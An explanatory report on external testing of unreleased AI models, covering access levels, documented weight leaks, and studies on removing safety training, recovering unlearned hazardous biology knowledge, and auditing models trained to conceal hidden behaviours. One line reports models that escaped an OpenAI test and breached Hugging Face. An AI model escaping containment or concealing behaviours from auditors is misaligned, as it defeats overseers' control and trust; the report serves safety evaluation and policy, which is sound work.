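# Sharing unreleased model weights with external testers, and the record of leaks

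## Model weights, forms of access and what counts as a leak

Before a company releases an AI model, it often lets outsiders test it, including university researchers, specialist testing firms and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. They look for faults and dangerous abilities that the developer's own staff missed. Most work through an interface, sending the model requests and reading its responses. Some tests require access to the model's internals. For these, the developer can let testers work on the model while it stays on the developer's machines, or send them the model as a file, which anyone who has it can copy. Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and by March people without approval were downloading it. In January 2024, a Mistral model leaked through a customer with early access.

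### The weight file

A model's weights are the numbers that training sets and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) lists them among a model's main components, along with the training data and the code. Most of the money spent on developing a model goes into training, which produces the weights. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger of the two models took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips and produced 116.8 billion weights, stored in a 60.8 GiB file that fits on a memory stick.

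OpenAI shrank the file by rounding the weights, a step called quantisation. Developers commonly store a weight in 16 bits, and at that precision this model would take up well over 200 GB. OpenAI stored more than nine tenths of the weights at about 4.25 bits each, so the model runs on a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. The smaller model, with 20.9 billion weights, needs as little as 16 GB, which many laptops have. Anyone who holds a full-precision file can quantise it too, usually with some loss of quality, so a model's size does little to contain a leak.

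A model is open-weight when its developer lets anyone download its weights. Özcan and colleagues avoid calling such models "open source" because the training data and much of the code usually stay private. A closed model's weights stay with the developer, and other people use the model through an app or a programming interface.

Anyone who has downloaded a model can run it with free software on a powerful enough computer, without going through the developer. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes the safeguards that are lost as a result. Companies that sell access to closed models use filters to catch dangerous requests and answers, but someone running the weights at home can leave the filters out. The companies also watch for misuse and close accounts, but a person running the model at home doesn't need an account.

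One safeguard is copied along with the weights, because training a model to refuse harmful requests changes the weights themselves. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, can remove it. Each example typically pairs a request with a reply, and the training adjusts the weights slightly to make such replies more likely. Developers teach refusal largely in this way, using examples of refusals, so someone who has the weights can undo it by training the model on examples of compliance.

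Fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training cheaply. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects the early results: Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing, Yang and colleagues needed roughly a hundred examples, and Qi and colleagues found that even harmless training data weakens refusals. Zhan and colleagues did something similar to a closed model through its developer's paid fine-tuning service, though the developer could see that traffic and cut it off. Developers also remove refusals on purpose, producing "helpful-only" versions that they use to measure what a model can do when it does not refuse.

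Those attacks date from 2023, and researchers have since tried to build models that resist them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports progress from filtering text about biological hazards out of the training data, which made a model over ten times more resistant to learning the subject through fine-tuning than safeguards added after training did. The best of these safeguards withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues doubt that withstanding even far more steps would mean much, since thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They also point out that a model with no knowledge of biological threats can still answer questions about them if someone supplies the relevant text. Filtering can therefore keep some knowledge out of the weights, but anyone who has them can still change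 what the model refuses to answer.

The developer also cannot take the file back. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and returned to the earlier version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month and which OpenAI could not withdraw. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that hosting sites such as Hugging Face can remove a model, which is a significant barrier for casual users, though determined ones will find another copy.

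### What a leak changes under each plan

Here, a leak means weights reaching people the developer had not authorised. The harm it does depends heavily on what the developer planned to do with the model.

If a developer already plans to publish a model's weights, a leak makes them public early, and the loss is whatever the remaining tests would have changed. Those tests might have led to a small fix or, occasionally, a decision not to publish. OpenAI planned to publish the weights of gpt-oss, and before release it fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker might. Its safety advisers concluded that even these versions stayed below the level that OpenAI's rules call "High". On most of the biological tests, at least one model that anyone could already download came close to matching them. After those results, a leak a week before release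 would have added little marginal risk, meaning risk on top of what existing models and tools already pose. The risk from a leak before the tests would have been unknown at the time.

If a developer plans to keep a model closed, a leak immediately and permanently removes all its controls, including filters, monitoring and the ability to roll back a bad version. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that whoever obtained the weights would also face none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressure that a company does. The model is probably also better than any available for download. The report puts the lead of the best closed models at less than a year, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates of 6 to 12 months, and the Singapore document puts it at "only several months". A leak of a leading closed model would immediately eliminate that lead. Developers of closed models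 therefore have far more reason to refuse a request for a copy.

Some developers have not decided whether to release a model's weights, and want the tests to help them decide. Thinking Machines, an AI company that released the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026, describes this approach in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. Access widens in stages, from questions through an interface, to fine-tuning on the company's servers, to open weights. A model moves to the next stage only when the evidence supports it, and it may never reach the last one. Inkling reached it after early testing by Scale AI, Handshake AI, FAR.AI and Apollo Research. A leak partway through releases the weights before the developer has decided, and nobody can reverse that. The damage is also hardest to estimate in this case, because the tests that would measure it are unfinished.

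### How deep the access goes

Early access is any access outsiders get to a model before its public release, with or without the weights. The most limited form is black-box access, where testers choose the inputs and see only the outputs. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) includes in this category being able to question a helpful-only version of the model, read its raw reasoning and switch off its safety filters.

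Grey-box access gives testers part of a model's internals. They might see the probability the model gave to each possible next word, which lets them reach a reliable estimate from fewer samples, or they might fine-tune the model on their own data. With white-box access, testers can use all of the internals. They can read and alter the values the model computes while producing an answer (its activations), and they can use its gradients, which show how a small change anywhere in the model would change the result. The border between the two is not firmly settled. Charnock and colleagues treat ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box, while *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the white-box techniques.

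Testers can have white-box access without holding the weight file on their own machines. The 2024 paper calls this "de facto white-box" access: testers can run any process they like on the model but cannot copy its parameters. It is the deepest form of hosted access. The paper compares ten ways of testing a model, from plain question sets to gradient-based attacks and fine-tuning, and de facto white-box access permits all ten. Full white-box access adds only the ability to copy the parameters, so in principle a tester who receives the file gains no new kind of test.

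Casper, Ezell and colleagues say that designing an interface that is flexible, complete and secure is an open research problem, and they warn that a tester could calculate the weights from some internal values. Testers can also work in a secure room at the developer's offices, which avoids some of these problems but requires travel and time from everyone.

Charnock and colleagues define three access levels that combine depth of access with the information and time testers need. The levels are meant to help interpret the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code under the EU's AI Act, which asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access without defining the term.

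| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including helpful-only versions, raw reasoning and filters that testers can switch off | Basic: for example the system prompt, the topics left out of training and a list of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Grey-box: adds fine-tuning on the testers' own data, word probabilities and control over how the model picks its words | Substantial: adds how the developer ran its own tests and configured the model | At least 20 business days |
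| AL3 | White-box: adds full activations and gradients, and fine-tuning towards any goal the testers define | Comprehensive: adds full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues regard AL1 as the minimum under the code and AL2 as clearly achievable for the leading companies. In practice, access has sometimes been more limited. The outside evaluators Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the paper came out in January 2026, AL3 was still an idea, and no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

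AL3, as Charnock and colleagues define it, does not include the weight file. They expect developers to limit the risk by keeping the parameters on their own servers or by bringing testers on site. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, later adopt the same three levels but include full access to read and modify the weights in AL3. Reading weights on someone else's server is still very different from having a copy, but a developer and a tester who agree on "AL3" should check that they mean the same thing.

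### How weights get out

Weights can leak through an authorised recipient, through the developer's own mistake in uploading them, or through a break-in. The category depends on whose copy leaked. Hurel and colleagues classify the LLaMA leak as "accidental exposure" because they blame human and technical errors and weak protections at Meta. For a developer deciding whether to share weights, it belongs with the leaks through recipients, since it followed from sending the model to outsiders. A theft from a tester's computers belongs there too, because without the sharing there would have been nothing to steal.

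Upload mistakes can happen without any outsider, for example when an employee publishes a file too soon or a storage folder has the wrong setting. Anthropic made such a mistake in March 2026. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms leaked model marks a step change in reasoning*, a default setting made uploaded files public and left nearly 3,000 internal documents open to anyone, including drafts about an unreleased model. The documents did not include weights, so nobody could run the model from them, and the incident does not count as a leak here.

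A recent break-in, which did not involve external testers, was at Fireworks AI, a US company that runs AI models for its customers. On 6 October 2026 it noticed that someone was using its internal credentials. Later that month, intruders attacked a cloud provider that hosted its development machines, and on 24 October they used that provider to reach the machines (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). Fireworks at first detected no unauthorised access to customers' models, but in November it said that the intruders had reached customers' datasets and incomplete model weights (林, 2026, *警惕AI資安風險*). How useful the weights are depends on which parts were missing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025, so even a partial case is notable.

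A company can also copy a rival's model without obtaining its weights. In distillation, it sends the model huge numbers of requests and trains its own model on the answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies accused six China-based firms of doing this to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Hurel and colleagues count distillation as model theft, but it is not a leak in the sense used here because the original weights are never transferred. Withholding the weights from testers does not prevent it.

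Of the three routes, only leaks through recipients are a risk of sharing a model with testers. A developer that gives outsiders no access can still upload the wrong file, and intruders can still break in. Hosted access reduces the risk from sharing but doesn't quite remove it. Someone who steals a tester's login can do whatever the tester's session allows, but would have to break through further defences to reach the weights file.

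## How unreleased weights have leaked, case by case

Since 2022, weights that developers shared with a limited group have reached the public in at least four cases: Stable Diffusion, LLaMA, Stable Diffusion XL 0.9 and a Mistral model known as "miqu". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B leaked about a day early, apparently because someone left an upload visible, and a similar mistake with OpenAI's gpt-oss probably exposed no weights. Intruders were responsible for two more cases, at NovelAI and Fireworks AI. The evidence is uneven. Mistral's chief executive publicly explained his company's leak within days, while the Stable Diffusion case rests on a single news report.

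### Leaks through recipients

Stability AI, a London company, built the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion with the video-software company Runway and a research group at LMU Munich, and released it in two steps. From 10 August 2022, only researchers could request access and download the weights from Hugging Face, with a public release to follow "soon", according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. The company also had over 10,000 beta testers making 1.7 million images a day, but they used the model through a chat service and had no file to pass on. Anyone with the file could run it immediately on an ordinary gaming computer with less than 10 GB of graphics memory.

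The weights appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board, before the public release on 22 August. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* dates the leak to 17 August, a week after the researcher stage began. The entry is mainly about 4chan users making pornographic fakes of celebrities, so this may be the date of the abuse rather than the upload. It cites one TechCrunch article and says only that the model "was reportedly leaked". Stability AI does not seem to have said who was responsible. Only the company, its partners and the approved researchers had the file, so one of the researchers is the most likely source.

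The LLaMA leak is much better documented. Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with between 7 and 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. Meta said in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) that it would grant access case by case to academic researchers, people in government and civil society, and industry laboratories around the world. The licence allowed research but not commercial use. Meta hoped outsiders would work on the models' bias, toxic comments and invented facts, which few people could study without a large model of their own.

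Meta described how to get the files in *LLaMA*, the instructions it published on GitHub with its code. An applicant filled in a Google form. If Meta approved the request, it emailed the applicant a signed link, a web address containing a code that the server accepts as proof of permission. The applicant pasted the link into a small download script and ran it to fetch the weights. The server checked the code but could not check who was using it, so the link worked for anyone who had it.

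The sources disagree by a day about when LLaMA's weights first leaked as a torrent, a download that users' computers pass to each other in pieces. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* both give Friday, 3 March. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* reports that a user called "llamanon" posted a torrent on 4chan's technology board at about 9:45 pm Indian time on Thursday, 2 March. That was Thursday morning in the United States, so time zones can't explain the difference.

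There may have been two torrents. The Indian magazine reported that llamanon posted only the smallest and largest models, but the torrent in circulation by 4 March held all four. A partial copy on Thursday and a full one on Friday would fit both dates, though nobody has shown that this happened. Thursday 2 March is the better date for the first post because the magazine gives an hour and a username. The leak therefore came six days after the announcement, or seven by the American count. The leaker had the weights for less time than that, because Meta first had to approve the application.

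The leaker also left a personal download link in the torrent. Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who publishes as shawwn, found it while downloading the torrent, which was going to take more than 16 hours. Among the files that had already arrived was Meta's download script, with the link still in it. The leaker had apparently run the script and then shared the whole folder. Presser tried the link, and Meta's server sent him the weights at 220 MB per second.

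He then published the link. In his notes on GitHub, he wrote that the full set was about 235 GB and that a complete download took 98 minutes. Meta shut the link off a couple of hours after he published it. The notes date from about 4 March, so for a day or two after the leak, anyone who looked inside the torrent could have downloaded the weights directly from Meta.

The link is the best evidence that the weights came from an approved recipient. Presser doubted that a Meta employee was responsible, because Meta made such links for the outsiders it had approved. He assumed that Meta could match the link against its list. A match would identify whose download it was but would not prove that the same person posted the torrent, because a colleague with access to the folder could have done so. Meta has not publicly named anyone.

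Meta only partly confirmed the leak. It declined to tell The Verge whether the files were genuine or where they came from, but Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, compared them with the official release for the outlet and found that they matched. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta did not deny the leak and said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". It also sent GitHub a copyright notice about an "unauthorized distribution of Meta Properties", which it would be unlikely to do if the files were fake.

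Meta had not announced an open release of LLaMA, so there is no official date to compare the leak with. Its successor, Llama 2, came out with open weights in July 2023, more than four months after the leak. Vice described the LLaMA leak as the first of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model. That is fair if "major" excludes Stability AI and NovelAI, which had both lost control of weights in 2022.

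Stability AI had another leak that summer. On 22 June 2023 it announced SDXL 0.9, a preview of a larger image model, and let people apply through Hugging Face for the weights under a research licence that barred commercial use. By early July, copies were circulating as torrents. Nobody seems to have publicly identified the source. The early July date is based on when hobbyists began running and discussing the files, so the first copy may have leaked a little earlier. Stability AI had already said it would publish version 1.0, which came out on 26 July, so the leak gave people a version of the model only a few weeks early.

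The Mistral leak began on or about 28 January 2024, when a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. A link to it appeared on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat reported the clues that pointed to Mistral, a Paris AI company. The model's page gave the same prompt format as Mistral's models. The files were also quantised, and Maxime Labonne, a machine learning scientist at JP Morgan, wondered whether "miqu" was short for "Mistral Quantized". Some people suspected that Mistral itself had leaked the model, since it had recently released another one, Mixtral, by posting a torrent.

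Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model. Mistral had retrained it from Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers. Mensch said the company had distributed the model "quite openly", but he did not say how many customers had it or on what terms. This is the only case where the developer has publicly said how the weights got out.

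He also said that the main training had finished on 27 September 2023, the day Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B. No customer could have had the finished model before then, so the leak came at most four months after sharing began, and possibly much sooner. Mistral had not announced a public release of the model.

Mensch's "old model" was still strong. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that it equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open-weight model at the time, in most early community tests. In some, it beat Mistral Medium, which Mistral offered only through an interface. These were quick tests by enthusiasts, so the exact ranking is doubtful, but they suggest that a company can lose something close to its best closed product through a leaked copy it no longer considers important.

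### Uploads shortly before a release

Meta released Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024, according to its licence. The files for the largest version, which has 405 billion weights, leaked the day before. GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked*, a release-day newsletter, says they were "accidentally" exposed in a Hugging Face repository and that a download then appeared on 4chan. NewBeeNLP's *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta’s Newest LLM* says a user reported the leak early on 23 July. NewBeeNLP is a Chinese publication, and early morning in China was still 22 July in California, so the two accounts agree. A Chinese blog post of 23 July, *Llama-3.1?405B参数?开源却是最好的模型?* (2024), also describes links to the files that had appeared a few hours earlier.

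The sources give the size as almost 820 GB, about 800 GB and 763.84 GB. The first and last are the same figure in different units, since many programs count a gigabyte as 2³⁰ bytes, which makes 820 billion bytes about 764 GB. At 16 bits per weight, 405 billion weights take up 810 billion bytes, so the files were the right size for the complete, unquantised model. Few people could have run it, because it needs several data-centre graphics processors.

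It is less clear who made the mistake. According to NewBeeNLP, the repository's owner apparently failed to make it private in time, but the article does not name the owner. It may have been Meta's own staff preparing the launch, or a partner that had received the files early. Several cloud companies offered the model on launch day, so they almost certainly had the files beforehand. The Chinese blog post mentions two other signs of the coming launch, a still-empty download page that had appeared in Google's index and test scores for the new model in a project run by Microsoft's cloud service Azure. Microsoft therefore probably had early access to the model, or at least to its results. Meta does not appear to have explained the leak.

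OpenAI's slip came on 1 August 2025, four days before it released gpt-oss. Daws (2025), in *Leak suggests OpenAIs open-source AI model release is imminent*, described deleted repositories and configuration files that pointed to a model of up to 120 billion weights. TAO Daily's repost of the article names two of the repositories, yofo-deepcurrent/gpt-oss-120b and yofo-wildflower/gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI staff were members of the accounts that held them, so the upload was almost certainly OpenAI's.

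It is harder to establish whether anyone could download the weights, but probably nobody did. A configuration file is a short text file that describes a model's structure, including its size and how its parts fit together. It contains enough for a news story about the model, but nobody can run the model from it. The details that circulated on 1 August were the kind found in a configuration file, such as the model's division into 128 "experts", which are groups of weights. The model uses only a few of these groups for each piece of text.

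A discussion on the forum Hacker News, reproduced by frontpage, supports the same conclusion. The headline was that OpenAI "leaks" the model, which the first reply changed to "uploads" and the next to "accidentally reveals". One participant wrongly stated that the smaller model was "dense", meaning that all of its weights are used on every piece of text. Someone later pointed out that the smaller model also uses experts, with 3.6 billion of its 21 billion weights active at a time. Anyone who had that model's files could have seen this immediately.

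None of this rules out a private download. At the speed Presser got from Meta's server, the larger model's 60.8 GiB file would have taken about five minutes to download, so even a brief exposure would have been long enough if the weights were in the repository. But no copy is known to have circulated before the release, whereas hobbyists had spread LLaMA within hours. OpenAI made light of the episode in its launch post, which included a sample exchange where a user mentions leaked details of the new model and asks about its experts, and the model searches the web for the leak.

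### Break-ins

NovelAI's image model leaked even though the company had not shared its weights and had no plan to publish them. The company sells subscriptions to tools that write stories and draw anime-style pictures. Its image model was a version of Stable Diffusion that it had fine-tuned, and customers used it through the company's website. On 6 October 2022, days after the image tool launched, intruders got into the company's GitHub account and other code repositories, and a torrent of code and model files soon appeared on 4chan. NovelAI told its users about the break-in and said it had lost proprietary software and source code.

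The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights. That finding is consistent with the NovelAI case only if the confirmation has to cover the weights themselves. NovelAI's notice mentioned software and code, and users recognised the model by reproducing the service's pictures with the stolen files.

In October 2026, intruders broke into Fireworks AI and reached incomplete weights. This appears to be the only other reported case from 2025 or 2026 in which outsiders gained access to unreleased weights. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* describes a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by models that had escaped from a test at OpenAI, but no weights are known to have leaked.

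### The cases side by side

| Kind of leak | Case | Who held copies, and on what terms | Weights out | Time since sharing began | Time before official release | What the developer confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient (probable) | Stable Diffusion | Approved researchers, by download from Hugging Face | About 17 August 2022 | About 7 days | About 5 days | Nothing known |
| Recipient | LLaMA | Approved researchers, under a non-commercial licence | 2 March 2023, widespread by 3 March | 6 days | No open release announced | That some people had "tried to circumvent" its approval process |
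| Recipient (probable) | SDXL 0.9 | Approved applicants, under a research licence | Early July 2023 | About 2 weeks | About 3 weeks | Nothing known |
| Recipient | miqu (Mistral) | A few selected customers, terms unknown | About 28 January 2024 | At most 4 months | No open release announced | That a customer's employee leaked it |
| Upload mistake (possibly a partner's) | Llama 3.1 405B | Meta and probably its launch partners, terms unknown | 22 July 2024 | Unknown | 1 day | Nothing known |
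| Upload mistake | gpt-oss | OpenAI's own staff accounts | Probably never; repositories visible on 1 August 2025 | Does not apply | 4 days | Nothing specific |
| Break-in | NovelAI | The company alone | October 2022 | Does not apply | No release planned | The break-in and the loss of software and code |
| Break-in | Fireworks AI | Fireworks AI, on behalf of customers | October 2026 | Does not apply | Unknown | That intruders reached incomplete weights |

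The three leaks through application schemes each came within about two weeks of the developer first offering copies, when the model was new and many people wanted it. A customer may have had the Mistral copy for months before anyone posted it. These are too few cases to show that broad schemes leak faster than narrow ones, though it would not be surprising if they did.

### Who the recipients were

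None of these leaks is known to have come from an organisation that received the weights to test their safety. Stable Diffusion, LLaMA and SDXL 0.9 went to general researchers, though the SDXL applicants included many enthusiasts. Mistral's recipient was a customer. If a partner leaked Llama 3.1, it was probably a distributor preparing to offer the model.

Of these cases, LLaMA comes closest to a testing programme. A Meta spokesperson told Vice that the company shares models with researchers "to help us evaluate and improve" them, and Meta asked for work on bias and invented facts in its announcement. Some of the people it approved were probably doing a safety tester's work. But Meta set them no particular tests in the announcement, and no release depended on their results. It approved people for general research and sent each of them a full copy of the weights. A government institute or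 a testing firm with a contract and a deadline is in a different position, so the LLaMA leak is weak evidence about either.

The Mistral case may be more relevant to sharing weights with external testers. Mistral had picked a small group of customers itself, and an employee of one of them still leaked the model. A developer chooses which organisations receive the weights, but any employee with access can copy the file. If ten testing firms each put five staff on the project, fifty people could leak it, and the developer may not know most of their names.

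The leakers also seem to have had similar motives. After the LLaMA torrent appeared, someone proposed adding its link to Meta's GitHub page, under a title about saving bandwidth, and included the address of Meta's application form as a joke. Presser, who did not leak the weights but helped to spread them, wrote that individual hackers should be able to experiment with the same tools as professional researchers. Mensch called the customer's employee "over-enthusiastic". These people wanted everyone to have the models, and nothing in the public record suggests that they were selling them or wanted them for an attack.

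### Why the record gives no leak rate

A developer deciding whether to send out copies can't calculate how often such copies leak, because nobody knows how many leaks there have been or how many times developers have shared weights.

The count of leaks is too low by an unknown amount. Every leak through a recipient in the table became public because somebody posted the files where strangers could find them. Someone who wanted the weights for a rival company or a foreign government would have every reason to keep them private. If the employee of Mistral's customer had quietly given the file to a competitor, Mistral might never have found out. The known cases are therefore mostly the work of enthusiasts, who are the least likely to hide what they did. These cases also involve models that hobbyists wanted and could use. A leaked copy of a dull or very specialised model might sit on a file-sharing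 site for months before anyone recognised it.

The number of times developers have shared weights is even less certain. Companies rarely publish who had the files before release, and journalists have no story when nothing goes wrong. The Azure scores for Llama 3.1, for example, suggested early access only because someone noticed them before the launch. There could be five or five hundred uneventful cases of sharing for every leak in the table.

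Even with a full list of leaks, the leak rate would depend on whether it is counted per scheme or per copy. Meta's LLaMA scheme leaked, so on that case alone the rate per scheme is one out of one. If Meta had approved a thousand people and one of them leaked, the rate per copy would be 0.1%. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one of *n* recipients does so is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 10% for ten recipients, 63% for a hundred, and over 99% for five hundred. The 1% is only an illustration, and real recipients differ from each other. But a scheme with many recipients can leak even if nearly all of them are trustworthy, so the LLaMA case cannot show how risky a single careful recipient would be.

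The lack of a known leak from a safety tester is also weak evidence that the risk is low, because safety testers have seldom held the weights of a closed model or, as of January 2026, even tried white-box methods on one. If testers had held copies on ten separate occasions without a leak, a true leak rate of up to about 26% per occasion would still be consistent with that record at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 3% would take about a hundred occasions without a leak. These figures also assume that the developer would notice every leak, but it probably would not notice a quiet one.

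## Deciding whether testers need the weights

Nobody can work out how often shared copies leak, so a developer should first ask whether its testers need a copy. Most tests don't require one. Testers mainly need to fine-tune the model, and a developer can let them do that on its own servers. But testers who can only send prompts miss important things, especially about a model that the developer plans to publish.

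### The case against testing by prompts alone

Casper, Ezell and colleagues made the best-known argument for deeper access in their 2024 paper on audits. They start from the fact that testers can try only a tiny fraction of a model's possible inputs. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, note that there are more strings of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) than particles in the known universe. Testers therefore have to guess which prompts matter, and if a model misbehaves only in response to one odd phrase, they will probably never type it.

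Black-box results can also mislead. A developer that knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault. When a chatbot refuses a request, a tester who sees only the reply can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked it. Testers can tell if they are allowed to switch the filters off.

Testers who can use a model's gradients can calculate which changes to a prompt would push it towards a harmful answer, whereas black-box testers have to search by trial and error. Casper, Ezell and colleagues note that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were prompts calculated using an open-weight model. Testers of a closed model can therefore get part of this benefit by calculating attacks on an open-weight model and trying them on the closed one.

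Internals may also provide evidence that a fault is absent, which prompts alone can't do. Casper, Ezell and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an auditor checking whether a model panders to its users' politics. An auditor limited to prompts can only collect replies and look for pandering. Access to activations also lets the auditor train a simple classifier to predict from them whether the user sounded liberal or conservative. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't adjusting its replies to the user's politics, though the classifier might just be a poor one. Casper and colleagues accept that such methods are still imperfect.

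The paper is a survey of many separate studies, some of them of image classifiers. It does not include an experiment where two groups test the same model with different access. Three of its authors worked at Apollo Research, a testing firm that would benefit from deeper access.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more emphasis on black-box access, treating it as the minimum for a useful audit. Black-box access carries less risk than deeper access, and its results reflect how the system behaves in practice. This is a good argument when the model is closed, since customers can also only send prompts, but a much weaker one when the weights are open and users can alter the model.

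### Recovering knowledge that a model had lost

Che and colleagues measured the difference by trying to recover knowledge that developers might think they had removed. They applied eight published methods of "unlearning", which is further training meant to remove knowledge of one subject and leave the rest intact, to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. The subject was biology that could help someone make a weapon. They saved eight versions of the model for each method and added one that other researchers had released, for a total of 65.

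They then attacked the models in eleven ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt. The other six changed the model, for example by fine-tuning it or disturbing its activations while it ran, and Che and colleagues call these tampering attacks. The score was the share of correct answers on multiple-choice biology questions, where guessing gets about 25%. These are the results for the original model and the best version from four of the methods:

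| Model | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, nothing removed | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Representation rerouting had the best overall balance of removing knowledge of the subject and keeping the model useful. A tester with only an interface would have seen the model's score on the subject rise from 26% to 28% under the strongest prompt attack and concluded that the knowledge was almost gone. After tampering, the model scored 66%, nearly as high as the original.

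Tampering brought seven of the eight methods back to between 57% and 71%, while prompting never got any of them above 39%. Only TAR resisted tampering, but it had badly damaged the model. The TAR version scored 1.2 out of 10 on a test of longer written answers, compared with 7.8 for the original.

Recovery was also quick. Every fine-tuning attack used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples, and for six of the eight methods a single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. All eight methods are applied after training. The effects of filtering the training data last longer, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues also report mixed results for filtering, including a filter that had little effect on OpenAI's gpt-oss. A developer that has filtered its data therefore still needs to run this kind of test.

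Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering attacks can help predict how well prompt attacks will work, which matters for closed models. The better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best of five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then tried a private prompt attack that most of the research team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning therefore usually gives a cautious estimate of what a clever prompt could extract, but not a guaranteed upper limit.

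They also tried to predict each model's worst result under prompting from its results under four other attacks. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks and 0.83 when the four could include tampering attacks. The share of variation explained, which is the square of the correlation, rose from about 59% to 69%. This gain is useful but modest, and a tester who can only send prompts would already have most of the predictive power.

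A smaller experiment used nine ready-made versions of the same model, eight of which other developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. Tampering broke the refusal training in all eight, but nine models were too few to show whether the results of tampering reliably predicted the results of prompting. The whole study also used versions of a single model with 8 billion weights, and larger models may behave differently.

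Che and colleagues held the weights of every model they tested, but the largest gains came from fine-tuning, so their results are good evidence that testers need to fine-tune a model but weak evidence that they need a copy of its weights.

### Studies that compare access directly

Few studies compare levels of access on the same models, and none seems to compare hosted access with giving testers a copy of the weights. The closest are three experiments from late 2025 and early 2026, in which researchers trained open-weight models to hide something and then tried to find it.

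In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. The information was a secret word for one model, a coded instruction for another and the user's gender for a third. A separate, smaller AI model was then given various tools to guess the secret. Black-box methods did best in all three cases. Tools that read the model's activations also helped each time, but less.

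Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *AuditBench*. They gave Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests or a habit of flattering the user. They used two methods to instil each behaviour and two to train the model not to admit to it, which made 56 models. An AI agent (Claude Haiku 4.5) investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

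With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools, all black-box, raised that to 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%. They used a second AI model to write many varied prompts and returned all the replies to the agent. The five white-box tools helped much less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but slightly lowered it on the models with the stronger training against confession.

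White-box tools sometimes made a large difference on particular behaviours. In one group, the agent found a hidden bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 14 of 16 with a tool that describes activations in plain language, and 15 of 16 with each of two black-box tools. When the hidden behaviour was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, no white-box tool helped, but the agent found it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs with a black-box tool.

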